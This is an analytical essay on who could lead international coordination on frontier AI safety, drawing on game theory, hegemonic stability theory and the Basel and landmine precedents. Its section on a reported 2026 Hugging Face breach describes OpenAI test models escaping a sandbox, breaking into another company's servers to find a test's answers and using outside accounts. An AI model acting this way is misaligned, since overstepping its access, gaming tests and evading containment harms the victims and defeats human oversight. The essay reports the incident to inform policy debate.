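# Which states or actors could lead international coordination on frontier AI safety

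## What leading coordination on frontier AI safety involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of developers, both companies and laboratories, train these systems using enormous amounts of computing power ("compute"), mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the compute behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). International coordination on frontier AI safety is the attempt to get governments and developers to adopt and keep to common precautions against accidents, misuse and loss of control. No world government can impose these precautions, so some state or other actor has to persuade the others to adopt them.

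A government can regulate the developers on its own soil, but that may not protect even its own citizens. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI products cross borders, as do the effects of accidents and misuse, so every state is affected by what other jurisdictions allow. They also expected rivalry to weaken domestic rules, because a state that hopes to gain power from AI has a motive to regulate lightly. Opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023.

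One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer contrasted AI with climate change, where everyone's efforts add up and each cut in emissions helps. In AI, they wrote, "safety is determined by the lowest common denominator", because one escaped system could do untold damage. This holds for the gravest dangers but much less for ordinary ones, since a country that requires testing before sale does protect its own buyers. The number of places where a grave failure could start is still small, but it will grow if training costs keep falling at their recent rate. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

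### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but was still checking whether the incident had affected partner or customer data. It had reported the incident to law enforcement and did not know whose AI was responsible.

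Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. They also used accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but not its customers' data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no human directed the individual steps. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts.

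Much of this looks like a domestic failure. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the UN panel's own press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026), a commentary for a Washington think tank, faults both the regulatory structures and the laboratories' security, and addresses its advice to the US government. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists only American inquiries, by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Nguyen and colleagues object to talk of "rogue" agents because it draws attention away from managers' decisions.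 If they are right, much of the remedy is ordinary company law, which does not require an international summit.

One international problem is that the victim of an AI incident may depend on the developer to disclose it. For five days Hugging Face could not say who had broken into its systems, and the public answer came from OpenAI, the company responsible. A developer in a country with no disclosure rules, or with a reason to keep quiet, might never have given one. European law offers only limited help. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters argued that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duties of the EU's AI Act, since the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Digital SME disagrees in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and its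 provider has duties to report serious incidents. Both are partly right. By OpenAI's account, the unreleased model drove the principal compromise, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data. EU regulators would therefore have a firm claim to a report on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role, but only a doubtful claim to one on the principal compromise.

Hugging Face investigated the attack using GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first had blocked analysis of the attack records because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Rules that applied only to American developers would not cover the models developed in other countries.

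### Matching, restraint and assurance

"Coordination" covers at least three different problems, and an actor well placed to solve one may be useless for another.

The easiest form of coordination is choosing a common standard. Everyone benefits from using the same one, much as drivers benefit from keeping to the same side of the road. According to UN India's *AI explained*, more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of guidelines exist, and they are fragmented and inconsistent. Ho and colleagues noted that such inconsistency may make developers unwilling to export to countries with incompatible rules. The parties may disagree over whose standard to adopt, but once they choose one, none benefits from abandoning it, so the leader has little to enforce. The leader does need enough influence or respect to make one option the obvious choice.

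Restraint is harder between rivals. Suppose two developers or states, A and B, would both be safer if they both delayed a dangerous system until they could control it, but each does best if it alone goes ahead. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance problem, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and goes ahead only for fear of being the only one to hold back. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The first in each pair is the value to A and the second is the value to B, and higher is better.

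| Choices | Restraint under rivalry | Mutual assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A holds back, B presses ahead | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A presses ahead, B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both press ahead | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Under rivalry, A gets one point more by pressing ahead than by holding back, whatever B does: 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if B presses ahead. The same is true for B, so both press ahead and get 2, though both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because A would gain by pressing ahead even if it knew for certain that B would hold back. A penalty for pressing ahead, or a reward for holding back, would help if it were worth more than one point to each side.

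Repetition can have some of the same effect. If the two sides face this choice repeatedly, and each gives up restraint for good once the other has cheated, then cheating gains a party one point once and loses it one point in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice for any party that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if cheating is detected and there are later rounds worth having. A party that expects one more year of pressing ahead to settle the contest will not care much about later rounds.

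In the assurance column, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that chance at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and pressing ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is worth more when *p* exceeds one half. If holding back while B pressed ahead were a disaster for A, worth −2 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that B would hold back. A leader with no power to punish can still do a great deal by giving each side good reason to believe that the other will hold back.

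The real situation is probably a mixture of these, and people disagree about the proportions. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, wrote in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* in September 2026 that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. That looks like a missing standard. He added that the companies move their thresholds for fear of losing their edge. This is rivalry, which a shared benchmark alone would not fix. On assurance, he thought the response of Beijing and the Chinese laboratories to proposals for a slower pace would show whether the willingness to slow down is "genuinely shared".

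Beliefs about the danger also matter. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled system would harm its maker along with everyone else will put a lower value on going ahead alone. If that value falls from 4 to 3 and the value of joint restraint rises from 3 to 4, the rivalry column becomes the assurance column. Ho and colleagues allowed for something like this when they suggested that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

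### What a leader has to do

The first job is to set the agenda, which means getting the parties to discuss the same danger at the same time and in the same terms. The leader may not control the timing. Some months before the breach, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. But a leader can prepare in advance, as Miailhe illustrates with the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone, but it supplied definitions and a forum for comparing data. Weeks later researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments agreed the binding Montreal Protocol. AI is a somewhat harder case, because the ozone hole could be measured, while scientists still disagree, as Miailhe grants, about the scale of catastrophic risk from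 AI.

Coordination needs someone to supply evidence. The UN panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for pooling reports. Governments also face what UN India calls an "evidence dilemma", because they want reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time enough exists. Many safety assessments come from the developers themselves. Küsters complained that everything the public knows about the breach depends on two companies' willingness to disclose it. The research groups METR and Redwood Research conducted an independent investigation, but OpenAI had arranged it with them. The UN panel drew on that investigation and on the companies' disclosures. A leader without its own access to frontier systems has to rely on what developers share.

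Leading also involves taking on burdens before others have agreed to share them. In the assurance column, whoever holds back first gets 1 if nobody follows. OpenAI's response to the breach gives an idea of what holding back involves in practice. It delayed some training runs and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. A leader would take on similar burdens in the hope that others would do the same, and could lose ground if they didn't.

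Where the problem is rivalry, the leader needs inducements or threats as well as a good example. Ho and colleagues suggested that access to advanced AI and its benefits could reward countries for joining a common regime, and that controlling inputs such as compute could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They warned that such control could also hinder harmless uses of the same chips and models.

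Verification, meaning ways for parties to check that others are keeping an agreement, supports nearly all of this. It raises *p* in the assurance problem, and when the problem is rivalry, it helps the leader identify whom to reward or penalise. Miailhe wants checks against covert development and deployment, and independent assessment of dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. The breach suggests that they were right to worry, since OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing even with full access to its own systems, and an inspector from a rival state would see far less.

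### How to judge a candidate

The actor that leads on AI safety can be different from the one that builds the best systems. The leader in capability has the expertise and something valuable to give up, but it also has the most to lose from restraint, and others may suspect that any rule it proposes is meant to protect its lead. Finland and Norway, neither of them a frontier power, launched a joint call by national leaders for control of frontier models in September 2026. Neither the United States nor China had signed it when Hindustan Times reported on it in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Starting such an initiative is a form of leadership, though it may not change what developers do.

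Four conditions follow from the tasks, and they apply to every candidate alike, whether a state, a group of states, an international body or a company:

1. Technical capacity. The candidate must be able to judge what frontier systems can do and whether a safeguard works, without taking the developer's word for it.
2. Control of compute or another lever. Chips are the obvious one. Money, access to a large market and access to the models themselves could also serve, provided that the others cannot easily do without them.
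3. Willingness to bear costs. Speeches are weak evidence of this. A delay, a payment or a lost sale that the candidate accepted before others had matched it is much better.
4. Acceptance by those who must follow. Rivals have to believe that the rules are more than a weapon against them, and smaller states have to see some reason to take part. Fudan University, citing UN statistics, puts the number of countries outside every influential international process on AI governance at 118. Few of them could build a frontier system today, so an early agreement on restraint might manage without them, but a worldwide system for reporting incidents could not.

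## Theories of leadership with and without a dominant power

Scholars of trade and money debated who leads international cooperation long before the question arose about AI. Some held that one dominant state has to provide the resources for it. Others asked how few states could do so together, or how an actor with little power could get the others to cooperate. Which view is right about frontier AI depends a good deal on what kind of shared benefit safety turns out to be.

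### One state that pays

Hegemonic stability theory is the view that international order and its shared benefits depend on one dominant state, a hegemon, that is willing to bear the burden of maintaining them. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, calls the economist Charles Kindleberger its father and finds its fullest statement in *The World in Depression* (1973), his history of the 1930s slump. Milton Friedman had blamed the slump on American monetary policy, whereas Kindleberger blamed the lack of a country to stabilise the world economy, since Britain no longer could and the United States could have but would not.

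According to a book review from the Independent Institute, the stabiliser keeps its market fairly open to goods that producers elsewhere are desperate to sell, lends abroad for long terms when other lenders pull back, and acts as lender of last resort in a panic. All of this is expensive, and the expense comes when voters at home most want protection. Countries that contribute nothing also benefit. Economists call such a benefit a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

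A large enough state may pay to steady the world economy even if no other state contributes. Suppose that doing so costs 10 and is worth 30 to all countries together. A state that receives half of the benefit gets 15, so it gains even if it pays the whole cost itself. A state that receives a tenth gets 3, so it will not pay alone. If every state's share is that small, none will act alone, although all of them would gain from a shared effort.

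*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent hegemon, which pays for public goods and lets other states free-ride, from a coercive one, which makes them contribute, much as a government collects taxes. In frontier AI, a benevolent hegemon might pay for testing, share the results and accept delays to its own systems. A coercive one might withhold chips from any country that refused its rules. Both need material power, but a coercive hegemon will find it harder to win acceptance, because the countries it pressures can reasonably suspect that the rules serve its own interests.

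The theory has thin historical support because it generalises mainly from Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. The political scientist Robert Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, objected that it could not explain the lags between a shift in power and a change in the rules. According to Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, other critics questioned the theory's premises that free trade is a public good and that only a dominant state could supply it. Gowa thought they overstated their case.

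### The Kindleberger trap

In a January 2017 commentary, the political scientist Joseph Nye called Kindleberger's worry the "Kindleberger trap". He feared that China might be too weak to help supply global public goods, as well as too strong for American comfort. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) uses the term for the danger that nobody will lead while the balance of power is changing, and that the world economy will suffer for it. It differs from the better-known "Thucydides trap", Graham Allison's name for the danger of conflict between a rising power and an established one.

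*The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap* (Buti and Bertoldi, 2026) suggests that an understanding between Washington and Beijing might prevent a clash but still leave nobody providing global public goods, because neither is ready to do so. A Brookings commentary likewise sees no replacement for the United States, and describes China as both unable and unwilling. Neither commentary treats a single hegemon as the only solution. Buti and Bertoldi would accept a broad group of countries, which they think Europe could help to form.

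Both pieces are about economic governance, and they apply only partly to AI. A lender of last resort supplies money that the borrower lacks, and any sufficiently rich country could do this. In frontier AI, the most powerful countries are also home to many of the systems that might cause harm. If such a country will not restrain its own developers, no outsider can make up for that by spending more.

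### Cooperation after hegemony

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted that American power had helped to build the post-war economic order, but denied that the order had to decay as that power declined. His argument rests on international regimes, the shared principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states form their expectations. States maintain a regime because it gives them information about one another's conduct, makes further agreements easier to reach and makes breaking existing ones harmful to a state's reputation. A state that leaves loses these benefits and would find them hard to rebuild.

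For this reason Keohane thought regimes were easier to maintain than to create. That more comforting half of his argument is not much use for frontier AI safety, where governments have agreed on many statements of principle but no binding regime of restraint that a departing hegemon could leave behind. He also argued that states can create regimes without a hegemon when their shared interests are important enough and other conditions hold. He was careful not to say that the economic regimes of his day had begun that way.

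Keohane also distinguished cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each state helps the others by pursuing its own interests, so there is nothing to negotiate. In cooperation, states adjust their policies to suit one another, which happens only where those policies conflict or could conflict. Rivalry between the United States and China therefore does not rule out cooperation by definition. However, Keohane cited studies of crises and experiments in which threats and rewards together worked better than persuasion and good example alone. This is a concern for any candidate that can lead only by example.

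His cases mostly involved the United States, Western Europe and Japan, which quarrelled over trade and oil but were military allies. A regime's survival among allies is weak evidence that rivals could build one for a technology that each sees as a source of military advantage.

*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (Bailin, 2001) argued that the United States had not acted alone as hegemon since the 1970s, and that a group of great powers had replaced it. If a group can fill that role, the next question is how large it has to be.

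### How small the group can be

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) studied choices such as wearing a helmet, where many players wanted a rule requiring everyone to wear one but would not go first. In problems like the prisoner's dilemma, he looked for the smallest coalition that gains from cooperating even if no one else does. He called the size of that coalition *k*, and a coalition of that size is a k-group.

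In the simplest case each contribution costs the contributor *c* and gives every actor, contributor or not, a benefit of *b*. With *m* contributors, each of them ends up with *mb* − *c*, and everyone else gets *mb*. The smallest viable group is then the smallest whole number *k* for which

*k* × *b* > *c*.

If contributing costs each of six actors *c* = 10, and each contribution is worth *b* = 3 to every actor, then three contributions are worth 9 to each actor, which does not cover the cost. Four are worth 12, so the smallest number of contributions that covers the cost is *k* = 4.

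| Number contributing | Net gain to each contributor | Gain to each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | none left |

With four contributors, each contributor nets 2 and each of the two free riders gets 12. If one contributor leaves and the other three continue, its payoff rises from 2 to 9, because it keeps the 10 it would have contributed and loses only the 3 that its own contribution brought it. So the group will break up if members expect the others to keep contributing without them.

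A group of four can hold together if each member expects its own exit to end the cooperation, because each then chooses between gaining 2 and gaining nothing. The expectation is reasonable because the remaining three would each lose 1 by continuing and would have good reason to stop. In this example, a group of five or six would produce more but lacks this protection, because one member can leave without ending the cooperation. If one of six leaves, the other five still gain 5 each by continuing, so their threat to disband is hard to believe.

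The condition is stricter when the four contribute year after year. A member that stays gets 2 every year, while one that leaves gets 9 in the year it leaves, before the others react, and nothing afterwards. Staying is worthwhile only for a member that values next year at least seven-ninths (about 78 per cent) as much as this year.

A hegemon is the special case where *k* = 1, in which one actor gains so much from its own contribution that it needs no partners. This fits Snidal's conclusion that hegemonic stability is a special case of international cooperation. His models also showed that a hegemon's decline may leave everyone better off. While the hegemon provides the good alone, the others have no reason to help. Once it no longer can, they must contribute or go without, and together they may supply more than it did. *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*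 (Hovi and Rasch, 1986) offered some support for the conclusion but found Snidal's defence of it ill-founded, and proposed a different model to support it.

The real participants differ, and their differences matter more for AI than for most subjects. A state with several leading developers contributes much more by restraining AI development than a state with none. Five countries without frontier systems could not replace it, regardless of the formula's result for six equal actors.

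Schelling pointed out that the number of actors outside an agreement can matter as well as the number inside. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share the cost. If they want to save the whales, they also need few vessels outside the agreement, because with enough outsiders hunting freely, restraint isn't worthwhile for the members, however many there are. A shared laboratory for testing AI systems resembles the lighthouse, and a few rich countries could pay for one. A pause in training is more like the whaling limit, because it could stop being worthwhile for its members if enough developers outside it kept training.

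### When one holdout is enough

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, sorted global public goods in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) by how individual efforts combine. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful effort from anyone. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, meaning that it depended on the country that did least, because the virus could spread again from a single place. Barrett dealt separately with mutual restraint, such as not testing nuclear weapons, and with the choice of common standards.

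Frontier AI safety includes several kinds of collective problem. If one laboratory found a reliable way to control advanced systems and published it, everyone could use it, much as everyone would benefit if one country deflected an asteroid. A single rich state or company could lead that work. Preventing a catastrophic escape is more like eradicating smallpox, which had to succeed in every country, at least if one uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm.

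In a variation of the six-actor example, any one actor could cause the harm, so everyone gets 18 if all six take the precaution and nothing if even one does not. Each actor still gives up 10 to take the precaution, so full participation leaves each with 8, as before. But if one refuses, the other five lose 10 each and get no protection. The smallest viable group has grown from four to six, the situation Schelling described as a "coalition of the whole".

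On the other hand, free riding no longer brings a reward. If an actor leaves the full group, its net benefit falls from 8 to 0, so each actor prefers to take part if all the others do. This is the assurance problem again, with more players. If an actor thinks all five others will comply with probability *p*, its expected net benefit from taking the precaution is 18*p* − 10, so it will comply only if *p* is above about 56 per cent. If it considers the five equally likely to comply and their decisions independent, it must be about 89 per cent sure of each one, because 0.89⁵ is about 0.56. With a single partner, 56 per cent would be enough, so each additional actor able to cause the harm makes it harder for a leader to provide the necessary reassurance.

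A weakest-link agreement on frontier AI needs every state whose developers could train a frontier system, plus any state where such a system could run without control. Most of the 193 members of the United Nations could not train one, so the agreement does not need them all.

Some actors may not share the payoffs above. One might doubt the danger, or value a military lead so highly that pressing ahead is worth 20 to it. Joining is worth only 8, so it refuses. The other five could still bring it in by paying it a little over 2.4 each, which covers the difference of 12 and leaves each of them with more than 5. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union both helped to supply the smallpox campaign in poorer countries at the height of their rivalry, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But no country had to give up an advantage to fight smallpox, and the payment needed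 to persuade an actor to give up a technological lead may be far above 12 on this scale.

Partial restraint can still lower the odds of catastrophe, so prevention is not strictly a weakest-link problem. If each of six unrestrained actors had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26 per cent. If four of them stopped, it would fall to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and the improvement would be smaller if the other two sped up to take advantage. Still, a coalition without every major power could be worth having, even though it could not guarantee safety. Its members would have to decide whether the lower risk justified falling behind those outside it.

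### Leading without dominance

"Political Leadership and Regime Formation" (1991), by the political scientist Oran Young, examines how members of a group come to agree and distinguishes three forms of leadership. Structural leaders turn material power into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leaders set agendas, convene the parties and broker agreements. Intellectual leaders supply the ideas and evidence that others use to understand the problem, and this form of leadership usually works more slowly than the other two.

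The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had all three forms of leadership. Chemists worked out in the 1970s how common industrial gases could destroy ozone. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, pressed governments towards a deal. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave large markets leverage. No single actor supplied all three forms, so Young's scheme suggests asking which form each candidate can offer and who might supply the rest.

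An organisation with little power can also work through others, which Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal called orchestration. It finds willing intermediaries, supports them with money, information or endorsement, and relies on them to influence the actors whose conduct it wants to change. The UN Environment Programme did this when it backed the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body whose standards many companies use for their sustainability reports. An AI orchestrator might support independent laboratories that test frontier systems and persuade insurers or large customers to ask for the results. It could not force a developer to hand over a model, so the arrangement would depend on the intermediaries having something developers need.

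A regime complex may have no leader. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) describes it as a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, development banks, groups of large economies and networks of cities. Klein and Patrick think the form suits AI because different tasks need different members, and because it allows progress through non-binding agreements while treaties are out of reach.

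They acknowledge that without a "high-level conductor", efforts overlap or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. Dissatisfied countries can also go forum shopping, turning to whichever body suits them or founding a new one. That is tolerable when the task is to share the benefits of AI, but for a weakest-link good it could defeat the purpose, since the country that most needs restraining may choose the forum with the least demanding rules.

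### The bank-capital accord

Two agreements from the late twentieth century show how these ideas work in practice. One began with the two states with the largest financial centres, and the other went ahead without the largest military powers.

Banks must hold some capital, which is money from their owners that can absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. Holding more makes a bank safer but can raise its costs. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress pressed US regulators to demand more capital. American banks replied that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, that had to hold less. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from the main financial countries had met since the mid-1970s, had not agreed on a common definition of capital.

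In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint capital standard for banks. They could apply it to foreign banks that wanted to expand in New York or London, and no large international bank could easily stay away from both. Japan reached an agreement with them that year and won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Basel Committee published a proposal in December 1987 and the final accord, later known as Basel I, in July 1988. It required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Many countries outside the committee later adopted it.

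Hegemonic stability theory explains only part of this. The United States was the strongest party, but it had not moved the committee by itself, and it gained a great deal from London's agreement. A k-group of two fits better, except that the pair did more than tolerate free riders. They exercised structural leadership, because they could put banks that stayed outside at a disadvantage and so make joining the better choice. The kind of institution Keohane describes also helped, since the committee already had the members and expertise and met regularly.

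The Basel Accord did not depend on Japan sharing the American view of the problem. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the main American aim was to shift costs onto foreign banks, and that the accord redistributed wealth as well as making banks safer. If that is right, other countries will follow a self-interested leader when staying outside would hurt them more than complying. The AI equivalent would be two large markets that admitted only systems meeting a common safety standard. But bank supervisors could inspect a bank's books and check its capital against the 8 per cent requirement, and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI system is. A standard that applied only to systems being sold would also miss those that developers used only internally, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

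### The landmine convention

In the mid-1990s, talks on anti-personnel mines under the UN's conventional weapons treaty required consensus, so any government could block a ban. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to negotiate outside that forum and return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo. A coalition of campaign groups and the Red Cross movement had already gathered evidence on the civilians mines killed and maimed, and had turned an arms-control question into a humanitarian one.

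In Oslo, the United States asked for changes to the draft convention, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join, nor did Russia or China. Even so, 122 states signed the convention in December 1997. It took effect in 1999 and eventually had more than 160 parties, which have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

Canada and Norway could not compel anyone to give up landmines. They led by convening and brokering, while campaigners and the Red Cross provided the intellectual leadership. A strict reading of hegemonic stability theory rules out this result. But each country that gave up mines reduced the danger to civilians somewhere, whatever Russia or China did. These benefits added up, so a partial coalition could achieve much of the total. The Ottawa method is much less appealing where a single holdout can undo everyone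 else's work.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and all cited the threat to their security. Ukraine, also a party, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, though the convention has no provision for suspension. Norway, which also borders Russia, has remained a party.

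These departures fit Schelling's point about whalers. A powerful state outside the agreement changed its conduct, and that altered the value of restraint for the members closest to it. The five could also leave without ending the convention, so the fear of destroying it did not hold them back. Finland is an awkward case for anyone hoping to repeat the Ottawa method for AI. In September 2026, eight months after leaving the convention, it joined Norway in launching the call for control of frontier models. Finnish leaders may be sincere about AI, but their recent withdrawal shows that a state can abandon a promise made without the great powers when one of those powers becomes threatening.

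### What scholars have applied to AI

Research on AI has used the regime complex more than the other theories above. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe the existing bodies as a weak regime complex because they have some links but mostly work separately. Fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the organisation to implement its policy tools. Roberts and colleagues attribute the weakness to distrust between states, which see AI as a competitive advantage, and to the international institutions that might build trust, which are slow, overlapping and hard to reform.

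Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the links among existing bodies before creating a central one. They argue that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would need unprecedented powers, and that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. Supporters of controls on advanced chips dispute that last point. In the meantime, Roberts and colleagues suggest that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, could supply expert guidance, ideally at the request of the more representative G20.

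Their main precedent is climate policy, which turned to many smaller initiatives after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. The comparison is weaker for the gravest AI risks than they acknowledge. A city that cuts its emissions helps a little even if its neighbours do nothing, but careful testing in one country does not contain a system that escapes in another. Elsewhere in the article, they write that agreement among China, the EU and the United States may be enough to mitigate key risks, because the capacity to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated. This argument fits frontier safety better. It in effect proposes a k-group of three, although they do not use the term or work out whether each member would gain.

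Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more hopeful about distributed governance. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He expected fragmentation but found similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and security cooperation, pursued by different methods. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants governments to tell citizens when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies on human officials to keep final authority. Turbov calls such measures functionally equivalent because both let people examine and contest decisions. He argues that countries can cooperate without adopting identical rules.

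Turbov also treats convening as a source of power in its own right, because the host can influence the agenda and the resulting precedents. This is close to Young's entrepreneurial leadership. But documents record what governments say they want, and agreeing that accountability matters does not oblige any developer to delay a model. The subjects Turbov favours for cooperation, such as health, farming and climate adaptation, are also ones where a partial effort does some good. He argues that when rivalry blocks one forum, others stay open. That keeps discussion going, but it does not help if the state whose developers pose the danger will not agree in any forum to restrain them.

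*Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes being ahead from leadership, which depends on others accepting the rules and direction that a state proposes. Usain Bolt, for example, was ahead of every other sprinter but was not their leader. Buying or copying a country's technology does not amount to accepting its leadership. China's Huawei offered cheap and capable 5G equipment, but many governments still excluded it.

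A study of policy documents dated between 2016 and 2025 concludes that the United States has drawn mainly democratic allies, while China has attracted developing countries that want infrastructure. The contest between them will depend largely on which can gain and keep followers. The study concludes that the EU is not a leader, because few other countries have truly followed its model. Roberts and colleagues give the EU more credit, since companies may follow its rules internationally even where governments have not copied them. Company compliance may matter more for frontier safety, because if the handful of companies that build these systems followed a rule everywhere, it would make little difference how many parliaments had endorsed it.

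Fang and Zhang's account is useful for testing whether others accept a leader, but it fits the Basel case badly because Japan complied under pressure. They also study leadership in AI generally, and a country could win many followers for its data centres and technical standards without influencing whether anyone delays a dangerous model.

The closest work on hegemonic stability theory is probably *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023) by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala, which surveys AI in relation to the main schools of thought about world politics. Its subject is much broader than frontier AI safety. *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) treats the global governance of AI as a collective-action problem, the kind of problem that the k-group concept is used to analyze.

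No published work appears to apply Schelling's k-group, Young's three forms of leadership or Abbott and Snidal's orchestration model to frontier AI safety. None seems to apply Barrett's full classification either, although Suleyman and Bremmer use weakest-link reasoning, without calling it that, in their remark about the lowest common denominator. The closest application of the Kindleberger trap is from Brookings, which mentions AI in passing as one task for groups of willing countries.

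Calculating *k* for frontier AI would require estimates of how much each country with leading developers would lose through its own restraint and how much it would gain from the restraint of the others. Neither set of estimates exists yet. The losses would include lost revenue and delayed research, which economists could try to estimate. The gains depend on how likely an uncontrolled system is to cause a catastrophe, and experts still disagree widely about that likelihood.

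## The case for leadership by the United States

The United States could do more about frontier AI than any other state by regulating its own companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so a US law on testing or security would bind the developers of most leading systems. Such a law could lower the odds of a catastrophe even if developers elsewhere carried on as before, and no foreign government would have to agree to it.

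American companies also design the leading AI chips and sell access to many of the most capable models, and other countries want both. The US government could make access to either conditional on a country's safety rules, which would be structural leadership in Young's sense.

### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes how US leadership might work in practice. It proposes four institutions that would all use access to advanced chips as the incentive to take part. Belfield expected them to take years or decades to build.

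The plan begins with domestic regulation. Developers would take on extra duties for any training run above a compute threshold, which Belfield set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure several governments were then adopting or considering. They would notify the government before the run, report how they protected the model from theft, declare their large data centres and share the results of safety tests. These duties would tighten over time. Developers might have to complete a full risk assessment and eventually obtain a licence, while independent testers would replace the company's own. A developer that refused could not accumulate the chips needed for a frontier system.

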